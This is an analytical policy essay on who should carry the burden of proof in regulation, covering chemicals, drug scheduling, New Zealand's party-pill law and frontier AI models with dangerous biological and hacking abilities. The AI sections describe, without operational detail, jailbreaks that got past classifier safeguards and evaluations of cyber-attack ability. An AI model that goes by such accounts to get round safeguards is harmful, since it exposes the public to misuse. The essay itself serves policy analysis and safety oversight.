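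Industry argues that REACH makes European producers less competitive by imposing costs that their rivals elsewhere avoid. This is only partly right, because importers of chemicals must register them too. The argument is stronger for exports, where European producers compete with companies that never paid for the tests, and for finished goods, because a foreign factory can often use an unregistered chemical and ship the product to Europe.

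Industry also argues that some uses of PFAS have no good substitute. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, criticizes a study of European competitiveness requested by the European Parliament because it covered only six fluoropolymers. Fluoropolymers make up 24–40% of the PFAS on the EU market by volume. ChemSec also objects that an industry group verified one of the study's key figures. The criticism of the scope is fair, since a shortage of substitutes for these plastics is little evidence of a shortage for ski wax or cosmetics. But it does not refute the claim for the plastics, some of which chipmakers and medical device makers would find hard to replace. The auditors' report cannot settle the question either, because they did not examine the economic effects of restrictions.

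### Whether proof of safety should expire

A REACH registration has no expiry date, although a company must update its dossier when it learns something new. In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, but it missed its first target of 2022 and a later one of the end of 2025. The options it presented in 2025 included limiting registrations to ten years and letting ECHA revoke them. Together these would fix much of the incentive problem, because a company with an inadequate dossier could lose its market. They would also add to the work of ECHA, which already struggles to check what it receives. The auditors want the Commission to shorten the procedures for acting on harmful PFAS by 2029.

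For pesticides, by contrast, the Commission wants to remove most time limits on approval. A separate law requires the maker of a pesticide's active ingredient to show that the ingredient is safe before the EU approves it. The first approval normally lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to fifteen, after which the maker has to show again that the ingredient is safe, based on current science. A Commission proposal that EU lawmakers took up in 2026 would give most active ingredients unlimited approval. The main exceptions are the more hazardous ones that the law already marks for replacement. The Commission could still order a review of an ingredient.

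The EU reassessed chlorpyrifos because its approval was up for renewal. If the approval had been unlimited, the Commission would first have had to notice a problem and open a review. In 2019 the European Food Safety Authority advised that it could not set a safe level of exposure, partly because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The maker had the burden of proof, so this was enough to end the approval in January 2020. The parties to the Stockholm Convention, where supporters of a ban had to make the case, listed chlorpyrifos five years later.

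The best argument for the proposal is that routine renewals take up staff who could be examining more suspicious ingredients or approving safer new ones. Reviews often run late, and the Commission then extends the old approval, so the expiry date protects people less than it appears to. But regulators need evidence to choose the right substances to review, and makers would have less reason to produce new studies if their approvals could not expire. Longer approvals for ingredients with a good record would save much of the same work, and makers would still have to update their evidence eventually.

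## New psychoactive drugs: scheduling on thin evidence and a law that made sellers prove low risk

A pesticide maker that has to prove its product safe can try, because regulators accept a standard set of tests. In 2013 New Zealand put a similar burden on companies selling recreational drugs, but a year later it barred them from using the animal tests that its own experts considered essential. No company has since applied to have a product approved. The United Nations drug treaties put the burden of proof on those who want a drug controlled, but the standard of proof can be low enough for governments to list a new drug within months of a review.

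### How the drug treaties add a substance

The 1961 treaty mainly covers opioids, cocaine and cannabis, while the 1971 treaty covers most other drugs that act on the mind, such as amphetamines and LSD. Under both treaties, the procedure for adding a drug to the schedules starts when a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN Secretary-General and supplies its information. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence, and WHO makes a recommendation. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, then votes.

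The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as amended by the Protocol* (1975) and *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) differ in what WHO has to find and what happens during the review.

| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What WHO must find | Abuse and ill effects similar to those of a listed drug, or that people can convert the substance into one | That the substance causes dependence and alters the mind, or acts like a listed one, and "sufficient evidence" of actual or likely abuse on a scale that warrants international control |
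| Control during the review | The Commission can order it | Each government considers it |
| Majority needed | Simple majority of those voting | Two-thirds of all members |
| When the listing takes effect | When a government receives notice | After 180 days |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |

Under the 1961 treaty, WHO has to show that a drug resembles one already on the list in its liability to abuse and the harm it does. It does not have to show that many people take the drug or that anyone has died from it. This resembles the read-across that divided the Stockholm committee over brominated dioxins, but the drug treaty makes similarity the legal test, so nobody can object to the method itself. The 1971 treaty also accepts similarity, but WHO must then find evidence of a public health and social problem, which is hard to get for a drug that has only just appeared.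 The treaty's words "likely to be abused" help, because they let WHO act on a forecast.

The Commission can reverse the default outcome by ordering provisional control under the 1961 treaty. Governments must then treat the substance as a Schedule I drug before WHO has made any finding.

The 1971 treaty makes WHO's assessment "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". A government can still vote against a listing for economic or social reasons, but it cannot formally reopen the science in the way India did over endosulfan. A proposal needs votes from two-thirds of all 53 members, including any who are absent. If 40 members attended and 35 voted in favour, it would fail by one vote.

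### The nitazenes

Chemists developed nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids, as painkillers in the 1950s, but none became a medicine. Some are more potent than fentanyl. One of them, etonitazene, has been in Schedule I since the 1961 treaty was adopted, so WHO has an obvious drug to compare new nitazenes with.

In October 2024 WHO's committee recommended four more nitazenes for Schedule I, according to UNODC, the UN drugs office. The Commission accepted WHO's recommendations the following March (WHO, 2025). Two more nitazenes followed the same process a year later.

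| WHO review | Nitazenes | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Protonitazepyne, metonitazepyne, etonitazepipne, N-desethyl isotonitazene | March 2025 |
| October 2025 | Isotonitazepyne, N-desethyl etonitazene | March 2026 |

Five months from review to vote is fast compared with the Stockholm Convention, where even a smooth review takes about three years. But that does not include the time before a review, when a drug has to spread far enough for laboratories to notice it. WHO chooses which drugs to review partly on the basis of UNODC data on seizures and poisonings.

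The evidence on each drug was limited. Nobody runs clinical trials of an opioid that exists only on the illicit market, so reviewers depend on laboratory experiments, seizures and reports of overdoses. WHO (2026) describes isotonitazepyne as potent and "associated with fatal and non-fatal overdoses". This association does not prove that the drug caused the overdoses, since people who die of an overdose have often taken several drugs. The body produces N-desethyl isotonitazene when it breaks down isotonitazene, so finding it in someone's blood does not prove that the person took it. WHO's *Critical review report* (2024) on this compound is only 15 pages long.

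For an opioid with no medical use, this is probably enough evidence. The threshold for listing is low because a false alarm would do little harm, mainly to research, while a missed hazard could kill many people. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*, a 2026 paper on new drugs, warns that strict scheduling may constrain the studies needed to judge a substance's risks and possible medical value. A mistaken listing could last a long time because it discourages the work that would expose the mistake.

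When the committee has too little data, it can keep a substance under surveillance, which leaves the substance outside international control until a later review. It did this in October 2024 with 3-hydroxy-phencyclidine, a relative of the hallucinogen PCP, and with the stimulant N-ethylheptedrone. PCP is already listed under the 1971 treaty, so chemical resemblance to it was evidently not enough to justify listing 3-hydroxy-phencyclidine. Presumably the committee had too little evidence that people were abusing the drug on a large enough scale.

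The bigger weakness is that the Commission lists drugs one at a time. Protonitazepyne and isotonitazepyne differ only in how a three-carbon chain attaches to the rest of the molecule, yet the Commission listed them a year apart. Laboratories have detected more than 1,400 new psychoactive substances since 2009. The committee's October 2026 agenda, published by UNODC, included another nitazene and two opioids from a different family, the orphines. This may mean that makers are moving to drugs that governments have not yet controlled.

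Governments can avoid some of this repetition by controlling a whole chemical family. The ACMD, which advises the British government on drugs, drew up a definition of the nitazenes in November 2024, but had to widen it after learning of two new compounds it did not cover. A broad definition also controls compounds that nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless.

### New Zealand reverses the burden

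By 2013, New Zealand shops were selling 200 to 300 "legal highs", including synthetic cannabis. Officials had to find out what was in a product and show that it was harmful before they could restrict it. According to the Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018), classifying a drug could take up to two years after an expert committee had recommended doing so. From 2011 the government could ban substances temporarily. It banned 22 compounds this way in two years, but manufacturers kept changing their recipes.

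The New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* prohibited every new psychoactive product "on a precautionary basis" until a new regulator was satisfied that it posed no more than a low risk to users. A new nitazene is therefore illegal to sell in New Zealand from the day it appears, but the UN treaties do not control it until governments list it.

The Act was meant to allow low-risk products onto the market. One of its principles is that such a product "should be approved", and the regulator has no discretion to refuse one if the application is in order. Parliament also barred the regulator, for five years, from using an applicant's confidential data to approve a rival's product, so that one company's tests would not help its competitors. But the Act did not define "low risk", and officials still had to write the regulations on what evidence would be enough. It also exempted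 alcohol and tobacco, which would have had trouble qualifying as low risk.

### Interim approvals kept the old burden

Until the regulations were ready, a product could stay on sale if shops had sold it for three months without safety concerns, because the government worried that buyers would otherwise turn to the black market. The regulator refused to approve six products in September 2013, according to Scoop's *Authority refuses approval for six psychoactive products* (2013). By January 2014, 41 products were on sale in fewer than 170 outlets, down from an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 before the Act, according to Scoop's *Five Harmful Psychoactive Products off Shelves*.

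The Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2014) estimates that people bought 3.5 million packets of the remaining products in about ten months, for some NZ$70 million, and that 150 to 200 people may have become dependent enough to need professional help. The regulator withdrew 12 products after reports of seizures, psychotic episodes and other reactions. It could not act on many other reports because they mentioned only "synthetic cannabis" and not a brand.

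The ministry admitted that these arrangements kept the problem the Act was supposed to solve, because the government still had to react to evidence of harm. None of the 35 products on sale in May 2014 had gone through a full safety assessment. Public anger about them is therefore poor evidence against a reversed burden of proof, which did not yet apply to them.

### The 2014 amendment and the animal tests

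Many New Zealanders also marched and signed petitions against testing party drugs on animals. In November 2013 the cabinet agreed to allow tests only on rodents, after officials had mistakenly told ministers that rabbits were rodents. International guidelines call for a second species, usually the rabbit, in tests for harm to reproduction and unborn young. The regulator's expert committee advised that the Act could work largely as intended with tests on rodents and rabbits, but not with rodents alone, because the regulator would rarely have enough information to find a product low-risk and would have "no option but to reject applications".

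Parliament then imposed a stricter limit than the one the experts had warned about. The New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014* (2014) passed all its stages on 6 May and took effect two days later. It revoked every interim approval, ordered a recall and ruled out compensation. It also barred the expert committee from considering animal trials, except overseas trials showing that a product posed more than a low risk. Applicants may not submit even existing animal data, so they cannot use animal evidence to prove low risk.

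Stewart Jessamine, a senior Ministry of Health official, said in the NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* that "it is not possible to have a product approved without animal testing". Researchers are developing alternatives to animal testing that use human cells and computer models, but in 2018 the ministry still considered approval impossible until a suitable one was available.

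### Why nobody applied

The regulator has approved no products under the full procedure. By April 2024 it had received no applications for product approval, according to the Ministry of Health. In June 2026 the ministry's list of licences, *Psychoactive substance licence applications*, still included no manufacturers, wholesalers or retailers. The only licence holders were two universities and a public research institute, which import and study the substances.

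A company's decision not to apply is easy to explain. Let s be the chance of approval, V the profit from an approved product and K the cost of getting it through. Applying makes sense only if

s × V > K

An application costs NZ$175,000, an approved product carries an annual levy of NZ$88,000, and the first approval would take at least two years, according to the Ministry of Health. Suppose trials bring the total cost, K, to NZ$2 million. A product that would earn NZ$10 million is then worth an application if its chance of approval, s, is above 20%. Popular brands might have earned that much, since the 35 interim products each averaged about NZ$4 million a year in retail sales. But without a usable test, s is practically zero, and no profit is large enough to justify applying. A product that would earn only NZ$1 million would not repay the cost of the trials even if it were certain to pass.

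A reversed burden therefore becomes a ban if no accepted test exists or nobody can afford one. Some people worry that proposals to make AI developers demonstrate safety would have the same effect. But reversed burdens do not always become bans, as companies regularly win approval for medicines and pesticides. We can learn little from New Zealand's experience about how many products would have passed a workable test, because the country never ran one.

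### The right result or an unintended one?

Supporters of the outcome can argue that the law worked as intended, because sellers had to show that their products were low-risk and could not, so the products stayed off the market. People don't need a new party drug the way they need a medicine, so wrongly keeping a safe one off the market does little harm, and many people think it is wrong to make animals suffer to test one. SAFE, an animal rights group, calls the amendment "a massive step forward" in *Party pill testing on animals could be back on the agenda* and credits it with saving animals' lives.

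The government has also used the Act as a prohibition. In April 2026 it announced that canisters holding more than 10 grams of nitrous oxide would count as psychoactive substances, even if sellers claimed they were for whipping cream (New Zealand National Party, *Cracking down on nitrous oxide misuse*, 2026). The rule took effect in June, with an exception for medical and industrial canisters (NZ Customs, *Tighter controls on nitrous oxide have come into force*, 2026).

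The government's statements at the time are the best evidence that the ban was unintended. The health minister, Tony Ryall, rejected animal testing for recreational drugs but said low-risk products could still reach the market, according to Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed*. The ministry had considered an outright ban and advised against it, because a ban would criminalise behaviour that might be harmless and enlarge the black market. The Borrin Foundation's *Safer drug laws for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) calls the Act a promising response that was soon "hamstrung to the point of uselessness".

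The ministry's 2018 review concluded that the Act had failed to protect health. The market had gone underground, and coroners were investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to psychoactive substances. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013, when it was in force for less than half the year, to 172 in 2017, and 99 of them were of Māori.

These figures do not prove that the ban caused the deaths. Researchers saw fewer medical emergencies from synthetic cannabis soon after the 2014 recall, and police intelligence later found more dangerous varieties in circulation than when Parliament passed the Act. The recalled products were not safe either. But a ban on legal sales does not end demand, so its harms include those from whatever people buy instead, just as the harms of banning DDT include those from the insecticides that replaced it.

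On balance, the ban was unintended, because it defeated the Act's stated aim, but ministers had good reason to expect it. Their own officials had warned them in writing that a milder restriction would make the Act unworkable. A ban may still be the better policy, but Parliament should have debated it as a ban and weighed its drawbacks. Britain was more open about its ban in 2016, when it prohibited the supply of nearly all new psychoactive substances. It had found that it could not keep up by naming drugs or families of drugs, as *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* describes. If New Zealand's Parliament wanted a working approval system, it could have kept the tests its experts needed until they accepted an alternative.

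## AI models whose danger could not be ruled out, 2025–2026

New Zealand's drug sellers had no accepted test that could show a product was low-risk. AI developers have many tests, but these are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, since a model that fails today may succeed with better instructions or more computing time. In 2025 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each released a model without being able to rule out that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Each treated its model as if it could, under a safety policy the company had written itself.

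### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and required stricter protections for any model that reached one. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic explained that the policy also required these protections if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof, because doubt about a model leads to more control, although Anthropic both carried the burden and judged whether it had met it.

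The threshold was whether a model could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The most direct test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

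The group without Claude scored 25% and the group with it scored 63%, according to *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarizes Anthropic's test report. The ratio was 2.53, just under Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both scores were off by half that margin, in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.8 or as high as 3.8, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the limit.

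Someone with a good written plan still has much to do before they have a weapon. The Stack reported that expert testers thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that it also made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, quote Anthropic's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the stricter protections) and ask whether tests of this kind measure the danger at all. Their question is fair, but it does not undermine the decision, because poor tests are a reason for more protection when the developer has to rule out danger.

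The protections included classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the protections to block some legitimate questions and moderately raise its computing costs, and said it might remove them if further tests cleared the model. The loss from a false alarm, F in the threshold formula, was therefore small, so even a slight chance of helping a terrorist justified the measures. The decision is weaker evidence of what the company would have done if its policy had required it to withhold the model.

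### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced a similar question in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company's threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though all scored above the average human baseline of 40% |
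| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | The best model so far, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Ten questions that require a thorough search of the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, o3 |
| Designing new biological threats, as judged by outside experts | No significant help beyond existing resources |

Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought that it could help graduate students considerably, but that beginners would still need laboratory skills and judgement. The model also gave incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. This evidence did not establish what a determined novice could achieve over a longer period, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

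The developer applied the stricter safeguards because earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and because a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if no single improvement looked important. The second reason is a good one. If each of five releases raises a novice's chance of success by 10% over the previous release, the total increase is 61%, but a regulator who compares each model only with the one before would never see a large change.

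The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. One of the company's researchers said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them, according to Fortune (2025). NTI's *Risky Business*, an assessment by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without proof. A few weeks later OpenAI applied the same classification to GPT-5, in almost the same words. Such measures are provisional in principle, but later models are usually more capable, so the measures are likely to stay unless someone develops a test that can rule out the danger.

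### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic has since changed the rule it applied to Opus 4. Its revised policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling a dangerous ability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of its later test reports. One argument for the change is that a threshold every new model might have crossed no longer helps to tell them apart. But the change also shows the weakness of a burden that a company places on itself, because the company can rewrite the rule when the tests become inconvenient, which a chemical manufacturer cannot do with REACH.

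The policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, or AI speeding up the development of more AI. It applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models", not what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for proof, much as the 1971 drug treaty lets WHO act on likely abuse. But outsiders cannot easily check a company's forecast about its own products. Rapid progress also attracts investors, so the statement is not simply an admission against the company's interest.

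### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

With hacking, a model's ability was less in doubt than how much harm it would do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

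The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model soon afterwards. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could therefore say that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

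Some observers suspected hype. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part people had played in finding the flaws. This is a problem for any listing procedure, because the company held most of the evidence, and the restriction on access that protected the public also prevented independent researchers from checking whether it was needed.

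By June there was enough public evidence for a fuller review. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen tests and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Most of these tests measure the exploitation of flaws, where the improvement was clear.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 major organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but they had also begun spending much more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, found only one minor flaw with Mythos Preview's help and saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false reports and better judgement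 of which flaws mattered. Epoch AI still expected that wide availability would require much faster repairs to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

### A release with safeguards

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Classifiers passed risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions did not need this (Fortune, 2026). Only selected partners received Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic may have completed its safeguards during that week, but a review committee would have wanted to know what had changed.

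The main weakness of safeguards is jailbreaks, ways to get a model to do what its developer tried to block. Anthropic set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a minor jailbreak would probably unlock only something harmless. It still expected people to find some jailbreaks. A developer can therefore show that its safeguards withstood a given amount of testing, but not that they will never fail.

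### Open-weight models and the attacks of autumn 2026

Restricting access works only while other developers lack a comparable model or restrict theirs too. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose the greatest difficulty. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by AISI, found that the best of them performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

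In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The model scored 84.5% on a test of known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on a test of exploiting them, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI considers the first test too easy to separate the best models, so the second comparison is more informative. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai initially gave access only to selected security partners. By October people could download the weights, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

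AI-assisted attacks rose sharply that autumn. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, a pace of about 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many are thought to involve AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Newsweek reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

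These attacks show that people will use such tools when they can get them, but they do not directly test the April decision. The British centre said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It also thought that the methods were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have stopped attacks with other models. It is also impossible to tell from the figures how many more attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released it without safeguards.

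### Three rules for the same proposal

If a treaty on dangerous AI abilities had been in force on 7 April 2026, a government could have responded to Anthropic's announcement by proposing to list the ability to find and exploit software flaws at the level of skilled professionals. Whether the proposal succeeded would have depended on the burden of proof. Listing would have restricted models with this ability without banning them. Developers could have supplied them to vetted defenders, but would have needed a review committee to approve their safeguards before a public release, and could not have published the weights.

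| Rule | Decision in April 2026 | Control begins | Fable 5 in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer proves hazard | Probably a deferral | March 2027 at the earliest | Goes on sale without approval |
| The developer proves absence of hazard | Control applies | April 2026 | Allowed only if the standard of proof is achievable |
| Provisional control with review | Control for six months | April 2026 | Allowed if independent testers accept the safeguards |

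If the proposer had to prove hazard, its evidence in April would have been a company's announcement, followed soon afterwards by AISI's tests. These were good evidence of the ability but much weaker evidence that a public release would cause serious harm, especially as the tests left out active defences. A committee that had to find harm "likely", as the Stockholm committee does, would probably have asked for more. Epoch AI's review would have helped in June, and by October the proposer could have pointed to attacks.

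At the pace of the recent nitazene listings, with a review in October and a vote the following March, the treaty's controls would have begun in March 2027. A Stockholm-style review would have taken until about 2029. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the leading models, one as capable as Mythos Preview would appear in October or November 2026. It could take longer, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead. Even so, the treaty might have prohibited publication only after people had downloaded copies that nobody could recall. Under a lower standard, such as "reasonable grounds for concern", the proposer would have succeeded in April.

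**The developer must prove that the model is not hazardous.** Anthropic could not have shown that Mythos Preview lacked the ability, because it had just announced that the model had it. The control would have applied at once and required roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily. The rule would have mattered more for other developers. If China had joined the treaty, for example, Z.ai would have had to prove that GLM-5.3 was below the listed level before publishing its weights.

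Fable 5's sale would have depended on the standard of proof. If developers had to prove that no jailbreak was possible, none could have done so, and the rule would have become a ban on public release, much as New Zealand's law became a ban on party drugs. Developers could meet a standard that required them to show that independent testers, after a fixed amount of work, had found no way to unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic reported that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding such a way. The committee would also need a quick way to clear ordinary models, or it would soon have a backlog like ECHA's.

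Under provisional control with review, the proposer would need only plausible evidence of serious harm, and Anthropic's announcement, supported by AISI's tests, would have been enough. The committee could have ordered six months of control in April and listed the questions it wanted answered, such as whether the model could defeat active defences, whether safeguards held up under independent testing and how far behind other developers were. It could have approved Fable 5 in June or soon after. The control would have lapsed in October unless the members voted to continue it. By then the evidence would probably have supported continuing it for models without safeguards, since open-weight models still lagged well behind on exploitation.

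On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could produce the same results, which suggests that the order was largely a false alarm about this jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. The commerce secretary confirmed the decision, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

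The episode shows that a government can impose and lift a provisional control within weeks, whereas controls on a chemical take years. It also shows why such a control needs rules. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not give specific reasons, and the company argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company is probably right if any minor jailbreak is enough to take a model off the market. But most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, so a treaty committee would need its own testers.

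### Losses on both sides

Controlling a hacking tool can lead to successful attacks, because defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws. By June the first 50 or so organizations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If the treaty had kept the model from them too, many of those flaws would presumably have remained for an attacker to find. Graham and Wiener would call this a risk offset, because the attacks that the control allows do the same type of harm to the same people as the attacks it is meant to prevent.

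Selective access avoids much of this loss, but the remaining loss falls unevenly. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, bringing the total to roughly 200, while estimating that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but gets no help with its own systems. Giving the model to more organizations would not have protected them all immediately, however, since, according to Anthropic, checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

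Many of the lost benefits are unrelated to security. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and the best model for programming at the time, so keeping it from the public also withheld it from scientists and ordinary software developers. Safeguards reduce this loss but do not eliminate it. For example, the classifier that ended the June dispute blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

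A restriction may also help less careful developers. Axios observed in August that Chinese companies were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security concerns. If customers move to a model with weaker safeguards, restricting the safer one has made matters worse. The risk is greatest when a treaty has few members, because it binds mainly the developers that were already willing to be careful. A listing that covered most leading developers would reduce the advantage of being careless, so the risk is not a reason to have no treaty.

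A public release without safeguards would have given criminals a tool that could exploit flaws faster than most organizations repair them. A control imposed after a model is published may have little effect, because nobody can recall the model. A six-month delay matters much more here than for most chemicals, because the lead that the control is meant to protect is also about six months.

### The threshold, with illustrative figures

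Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, but warns that it is hard to estimate. The other figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would have raised the cost of cybercrime by 20% for six months, after allowing for the attacks that it helped defenders prevent. The loss from a missed hazard, M, is then $50 billion. Suppose also that withholding a harmless model from everyone for six months would cost $10 billion in lost benefits. Control is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10/60, or about 17%.

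| Assumption | F ($ billion) | M ($ billion) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the model for six months | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Vetted defenders may use it | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Vetted defenders may use it, but a rival releases an equal model after three months | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| The same, but the control lasts two years | 16 | 25 | 39% |

In the last row, defenders lose four times as much from the control, but it prevents no more harm because attackers can use the rival's model after three months. The true threshold would be higher, since defenders would lose benefits even if the danger were real. An expiry date is therefore more important for a control on an AI ability than for one on a persistent chemical, which remains just as harmful after ten years.

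AISI's findings make it hard to argue that the probability of a large increase in attacks was below 7% in April. On these figures, a six-month control that let defenders use the model was justified, even though nobody had proved that a release would do serious harm. The case for a two-year control was much weaker. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a release would have raised cybercrime by 20%. If the increase were only 1%, M would be $2.5 billion and the threshold, even with access for defenders, would be 4/6.5, or about 62%. Critics who thought the company was exaggerating could therefore accept the formula and still oppose the control.

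### Does the paralysis objection hold?

Both releasing and withholding Mythos Preview could have led to serious harm. A precautionary rule against any action that might lead to serious harm would have forbidden both, just as it would forbid both using DDT against malaria and withholding it. The paralysis objection therefore holds against this version of the precautionary principle.

This argument is much weaker against selective access. People in a sprayed house get the protection and the exposure to DDT together, but a developer can give a model to a hospital's security team without giving it to a criminal gang. Selective access is imperfect, because people can steal or resell access, but it keeps much of the benefit and avoids much of the harm. It also meets Steel's consistency requirement better than a complete ban would, if enough defenders get access.

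Open-weight models do not offer this middle course, because publishing the weights gives them to everyone. The regulator has to choose between allowing publication, which attackers can exploit, and preventing it, which deprives defenders of a cheap tool they can run privately. A developer can still publish the weights after waiting six months, but cannot take them back once they are published. This favours a short delay while defenders make repairs, though less so once an equally capable model is available elsewhere.

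## AI laws and bills that place the burden differently

No treaty covered AI abilities when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the European Union already had a law on large models, and members of the US Congress proposed several bills during 2026. Under the EU law, the developer of a very large model has extra duties unless it successfully argues that they should not apply. One US bill would ban models with certain abilities outright. Another, which Anthropic drafted, would require the government to convince a judge that a catastrophe is imminent before blocking a model.

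| Rule | Who carries the burden | What they must show | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, large models | Developer | That the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | Sales continue, with extra duties |
| EU AI Act, smaller models | European Commission | That the model matches the large ones in capability or impact | Sales continue without the extra duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, "precursor" traits | Government | That the system has a listed trait | The ban applies to any system with the trait |
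| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, other advanced AI | Developer | That it meets a new department's rules | Development pauses until the rules exist |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Sales continue |

### The EU's presumption

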